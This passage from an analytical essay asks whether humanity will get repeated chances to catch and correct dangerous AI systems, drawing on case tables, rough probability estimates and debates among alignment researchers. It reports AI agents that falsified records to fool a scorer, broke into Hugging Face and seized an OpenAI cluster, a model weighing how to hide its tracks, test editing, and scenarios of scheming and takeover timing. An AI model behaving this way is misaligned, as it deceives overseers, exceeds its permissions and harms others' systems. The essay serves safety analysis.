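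| ChatGPT's memorised text and failed refusals | About seven months for the text | Queries, plus smaller models' weights for automated jailbreaks | None traced, though people's contact details were exposed | Patches | Nothing deliberate, but training hid the text from ordinary tests |
| KataGo | About three years | Queries to a fixed copy | Lost games | Patches; broader defences failed | None |
| Emergent misalignment | About nine months after GPT-4o's release | Fine-tuning | None known | Retraining came close to a repair; other remedies were partial | None at first; some remedies left misalignment that only certain cues brought out |
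| Planted hidden goals | Not released; the Claude audits took days | Weights and training data; the team with only queries failed | None | Not part of the test | Yes, by design |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Main model not released; two months from the agents' first note to the attack | The victim's own security records | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | Better containment; new alignment training under way | Agents falsified some records to fool a scoring program |
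| Claude Mythos Preview | Testers found problems before any public release | Invitation; staff use for the worst failures | A few dozen incidents inside Anthropic | Retraining, then a filter on the public version | Rare attempts to cover up forbidden actions |

Only three of the cases have a clear delay between release and discovery, ranging from seven months to about three years. Three others involve models that the public could not use when the problems appeared. The only systems known to have maintained a hidden aim were those that researchers had trained to do so.

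### Flaws that are missing from the table

We can't tell whether outsiders reliably find flaws without knowing how many they miss. Most of these cases are well known because somebody found something, and flaws that everyone missed are not recorded. The planted goals are an exception, because the researchers knew what was there and could see that the auditors missed some of it.

The delays are biased too. If a 2022 product has a flaw that takes ten years to find, nobody knows about it yet, so averaging the known delays makes discovery look faster than it is.

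Some flaws go unrecorded even though somebody has seen them. Dropbox's staff got strange text out of OpenAI's models in April 2023 and assumed the models had made it up. Other people recognise a flaw but don't know where to report it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers did not know about OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting channels, or were unsure which flaws they covered. Only three of the 12 systems allow anonymous reports. The forms have between 7 and 53 fields and ask for different things, so someone whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to write a separate report for each company. The team found little evidence that developers publish the reports or share them with competitors, and concluded that flaw reporting for AI is "not working at present".

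The group has an interest in this conclusion, since it built a tool, also called FLARE-AI, that can send one report to many recipients. Security researchers have tried early versions, but the group has not yet measured whether the tool leads to more reports or faster fixes. The survey's implications for the optimists are mixed, since outsiders probably find more flaws than the public record includes, but developers hear about fewer of them than they should.

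Failures inside companies are even harder to count. OpenAI admitted its part in the July attack after Hugging Face had gone public and told the police. In *The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says OpenAI may deserve credit for coming forward, but may also have confessed because it expected investigators to find out. If it confessed for that reason, he wonders how many similar incidents nobody has heard about. The security think tank CNAS (2026) warns that policymakers and the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg".

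### How far the record should change someone's mind

A rough calculation with made-up numbers helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose someone gives even odds that people will get second chances with dangerous AI systems. Suppose also that, if people will get them, there was a 95% chance that outsiders would make the kind of discoveries they have made so far. How much those discoveries should raise the person's confidence depends on how likely the discoveries were if dangerous systems will allow no second chances.

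If they were 90% likely in that case, confidence rises from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If they were only 30% likely, it rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.30), or 76%. Optimists and pessimists can agree on every fact in the table and still differ this much in their confidence, because they disagree about whether that likelihood is high or low.

Pessimists have good reason to think that finding the flaws in the older cases was likely even if a later, much more capable system would give people no chance to correct it, because the older systems were not hiding anything on purpose. On the same assumption, the probability of seeing emergent misalignment and the July attack should be lower. Both involved bad dispositions, and if such dispositions usually stayed hidden until it was too late, people would probably have seen less of them by now. But the probability shouldn't be very low, because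 Yudkowsky and Soares also expect weaker systems to misbehave visibly.

More cases of the same kind add less evidence than independent cases would, because they all share the feature that worries pessimists, which is that none of these systems seems to have been capable of taking over the world. If the seven cases were independent and each was only 30% likely without second chances, confidence in second chances would pass 99.9%, which is absurd. One well-documented case of outsiders catching a very capable model with a hidden aim that nobody had planted would be stronger evidence than a dozen more leaks of training text.

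### A race between discovery and harm

Time also matters. Suppose a system has a dangerous flaw. Each month there is a fixed chance that outsiders discover the flaw, and another fixed chance that it causes irrecoverable harm. If discovery takes D months on average and harm takes H, discovery comes first with probability H / (H + D).

The table below is also only an illustration. It sets D at 12 months, which is within the range of the known delays. The last column adds the condition that the developer corrects the flaw before the harm occurs, and assumes that the correction takes another six months on average. Microsoft and Megvii took about that long to release new versions of their face-analysis products.

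| Average time to irrecoverable harm | Discovery comes first | Discovery and correction both come first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 8% | 1% |
| 12 months | 50% | 33% |
| 120 months | 91% | 87% |

Even in the last row, the overall risk grows as developers keep building new systems. If ten systems each had such a flaw, and what happened with one did not affect the others, there would be only about a 39% chance that outsiders would discover all ten in time.

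The model's weakest assumption is that the chances of discovery and harm stay constant. Outsiders may find flaws faster as more people look and as AI helps them search. But a system that concealed its aims would be harder to discover, and it would choose when to cause harm. It might behave well until it expected to succeed, so a long period without harm would be weak evidence that it was safe.

People can also discover a flaw through the harm it causes, as Hugging Face did. Learning about a flaw this way is useful only if people can recover from the damage.

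### Barak and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI, expects people to see many failures before an irrecoverable one. In *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, he agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody should assume AI will be safe by default, but he thinks they draw too sharp a line between current systems and superintelligence. AI's abilities have grown continuously, and it overtakes people at different skills at different times. Barak therefore expects the harm from AI failures to grow as those abilities do, while defenders get better AI too.

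Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of a country after trying him out as the pretend dictator of a town. People learn little from the trial, because the townspeople can still stop Bob if he abuses his position. Barak replies that there will be many generations of Bob, who will work as interns, then managers, then perhaps mayors. The last one could surprise everyone only if all the earlier ones had hidden their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at other tasks.

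Yudkowsky answered that gradual progress does not remove the step that worries him, from a time when people can observe failures and learn from them to a time when "failure kills the observer". After that step, people will have to rely on what they learned before it. Another participant replied that conditions before and after might still be alike in the ways that matter, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

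A further comment described how smooth progress could lead to a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI system's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and the system will try only when it estimates that chance at 23% or more. Its developer sees 22 days of good behaviour and then an all-out attempt. If the developer could influence the estimate, it could try to provoke an earlier attempt by making the system overestimate its chances by five points. The system would then act on day 18, but the attempt would still have an 18% chance of success.

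Barak objected that this example treats AI as a single agent that cares only about taking over. He expects people to catch some of the attempts, because there are many copies of each model and several companies release them. He also doubts that one generation of models would lie low for the benefit of a later one. But he accepts that people might see a series of growing failures and explain them away, in which case he says humanity would have had "many shots and missed them all".

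Events since then support Barak's view of how much people will get to see. One participant had said that repeated chances would be more plausible if AI systems were likely to do things like take over their own company's data centre before anyone caught them, but did not expect this. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters before staff stopped them. This only partly matches the participant's example, because the agents were trying to pass a test, not to control the company.

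The failures may not worsen gradually, though. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Cotra compares the attack with the typical cheating known six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test or opening an answer file. A jump from that to July's coordinated attack leaves researchers little time to learn from one kind of failure before they face the next.

The attack also leaves Yudkowsky's main point standing, because it was a failure that people could survive and study.

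### Studying systems that hide

Ryan Greenblatt, who later investigated the July attack, raised another difficulty in the same discussion. Scheming systems might be able to stay hidden once they reach some level of ability, but be able to take over only at a much higher level. Researchers could then study only the schemers below the first level, but their methods would have to work at the second. The schemers they catch may also be unrepresentative, because they are the ones that are bad at hiding. Near the first level, researchers could not tell whether a new training method had prevented scheming or only made the system better at concealing it.

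Greenblatt calls this scenario relatively pessimistic, and he thinks people will probably be able to study some systems that scheme naturally. But they may find only a few, and may have little time to study them if AI research speeds up. *Iterated Development and Study of Schemers (IDSS)* proposes that researchers deliberately build weak schemers, which are cheaper and easier to catch, and use them to develop ways of detecting and preventing scheming. The audits of planted goals already do something similar.

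In *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), alignment researcher Max Harms responds to Collier's claim that gradual progress would give humanity more than one shot. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. Engineers would know a lot from earlier spacecraft, but they would have time for only one attempt to deflect it. Harms agrees that a long period with weaker systems would help people get better at alignment, by letting them learn from failures at related and probably easier tasks. If a weaker system tried to take over and failed, people would learn something, but they would still have no experience with one strong enough to succeed.

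Harms is right that practice differs from repeated attempts. But this only partly weakens Collier's underlying hope, because practice on sufficiently similar problems can be enough, as it was for the moon landing. Harms is unsure whether the first dangerous superintelligence will closely resemble earlier models, and says this uncertainty makes him more worried.

### When trial and error stops working

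Engineers usually try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth argues that if people can align AI this way, they will probably survive, so anyone trying to prevent extinction should concentrate on situations where it fails. A sudden leap in AI's abilities or deliberate deception by an AI could make it fail, but Wentworth thinks some less dramatic causes would do so more reliably.

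Training can hide problems instead of removing them. Wentworth imagines a software executive who rewards developers for reducing the number of error messages. The developers switch off the messages, and the program keeps failing without any warning. Wentworth expects something similar when developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers, because this rewards mistakes that people don't notice.

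Two of the cases support him. ChatGPT's conversational training hid the text it had memorised, and some remedies for emergent misalignment kept the standard questions from detecting the problem. Both problems could stay hidden without the model scheming. Outside researchers eventually found both, so the process had not failed completely.

Another cause is that people may not know what to look for. In one of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works perfectly, but nobody thinks to ask whether people could easily turn it into a bomb, and testing it would not lead them to ask. Some harms also take decades to appear, as with leaded petrol.

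Outsiders may be most useful against failures that appear only when someone asks the right question, because many people with different interests will ask questions that a company would not. For example, researchers found emergent misalignment by asking a coding model about unrelated subjects. But more people asking questions would not have made the effects of leaded petrol appear sooner.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a later response to Wentworth, Harms considers an AI system that is mostly under control and accepts correction in situations like those in its training. He asks whether developers could improve it step by step until it accepted correction in general. Harms finds his own discussion somewhat unsatisfying and still thinks it would be reckless to try to build a superintelligence that accepts correction.

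### Would people understand a warning shot?

In August 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that there might be warning shots, but that they expected them to be unclear. They pointed out that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. The warning signs up to then had appeared in artificial tests or in a small share of attempts, so people could easily dismiss them. Yudkowsky and Soares expected that when later systems tried a little harder to escape, people would treat it as old news.

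People could also draw the wrong lesson from a more serious disaster. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies might say that they needed to build better AI quickly to defend against the next attack. Yudkowsky and Soares also point to COVID-19. Researchers still debate whether the pandemic began with a laboratory leak, but even the possibility did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research.

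When an AI model misbehaves, developers usually retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without working out exactly what went wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares contrast this with the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, and they traced the probable cause to a damaged wire near a leaky cooling line. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon succeeded.

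The July attack partly supports them, but it drew a substantial public response. OpenAI paused some training. According to Alexander's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* (2026), more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. Members of Congress proposed a law that would require companies to be able to switch off their AIs quickly, though it is hard to know how much of this the attack caused. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that little about the attack was new, and asks why people reacted to it when they had ignored earlier signs.

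People still disagreed about what the attack meant. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered it far from the worst misbehaviour they feared. Alexander criticises the economist Tyler Cowen for taking comfort from the limited damage. He compares this to being reassured by light rain at the edge of a hurricane, when the rain shows that the hurricane is real and people already know it is stronger near the centre.

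Alexander has come to think that most people refuse to accept an obvious danger until it arrives. He finds this partly encouraging, because early incidents may give people "a few extra chances along the way". He does not expect such chances with a real superintelligence, which would understand how people react to warnings and try not to give them any.

So far, Yudkowsky and Soares look too pessimistic about whether people would react, but they may still be right that the reaction won't be good enough. The comparison with Apollo 1 is also apt in one respect, because NASA could explain the fire well enough to redesign the spacecraft, whereas outsiders still cannot test OpenAI's account of why its agents misbehaved.

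### The pessimists' replies, weighed against the cases

The pessimists are mostly right that the stakes in these cases were low, but low stakes matter more for correcting flaws than for finding them. Researchers could have found KataGo's trouble with rings just as easily if lives had depended on its games. The low stakes did let Wu and OpenAI leave flawed systems in use while they tried one patch after another. Nobody could work this way on a system whose first serious failure was irrecoverable.

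The July attack somewhat weakens this reply, because more was at stake. OpenAI says one agent also took control of a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform. Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the public models or datasets on its site, so the damage could have been much worse. Failures of this size give developers practice with problems more serious than a chatbot's mistakes, as Barak predicted. It is too early to know whether OpenAI's changes will prevent another such attack, so the cases still include no high-stakes failure with a proven fix.

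Outsiders can find flaws in an AI system without a public release if they have access to it. Invited testers found worrying behaviour in Mythos Preview before its announcement, and auditors have found planted goals in models that were never released to the public. Release is the most common way for outsiders to get access, and earlier access usually depends on the developer's consent.

Cotra's experience shows how much access can matter. After reading OpenAI's first public statement, she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one had created several helpers. She also thought they wanted the answers to their tests. The transcripts and the message board showed she was wrong on both points, and outsiders without an invitation could not have checked.

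The cases answer the reply about concealment least well. Auditors had mixed success even at finding planted goals, and models have also concealed things that nobody trained them to hide. Alexander describes a test in which Claude Mythos came across an answer key. A tool Anthropic was using to turn the model's internal activity into words showed it considering how to cover its tracks. The agents in the July attack falsified some records of their actions, but Wijk and colleagues note that they did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning.

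Optimists can take some comfort from this, because it fits the idea that models will try to deceive people before they are good at it. But nobody can count the attempts that succeeded, and people caught these models by looking at their internal activity or private reasoning, which outsiders can rarely see in the leading companies' models.
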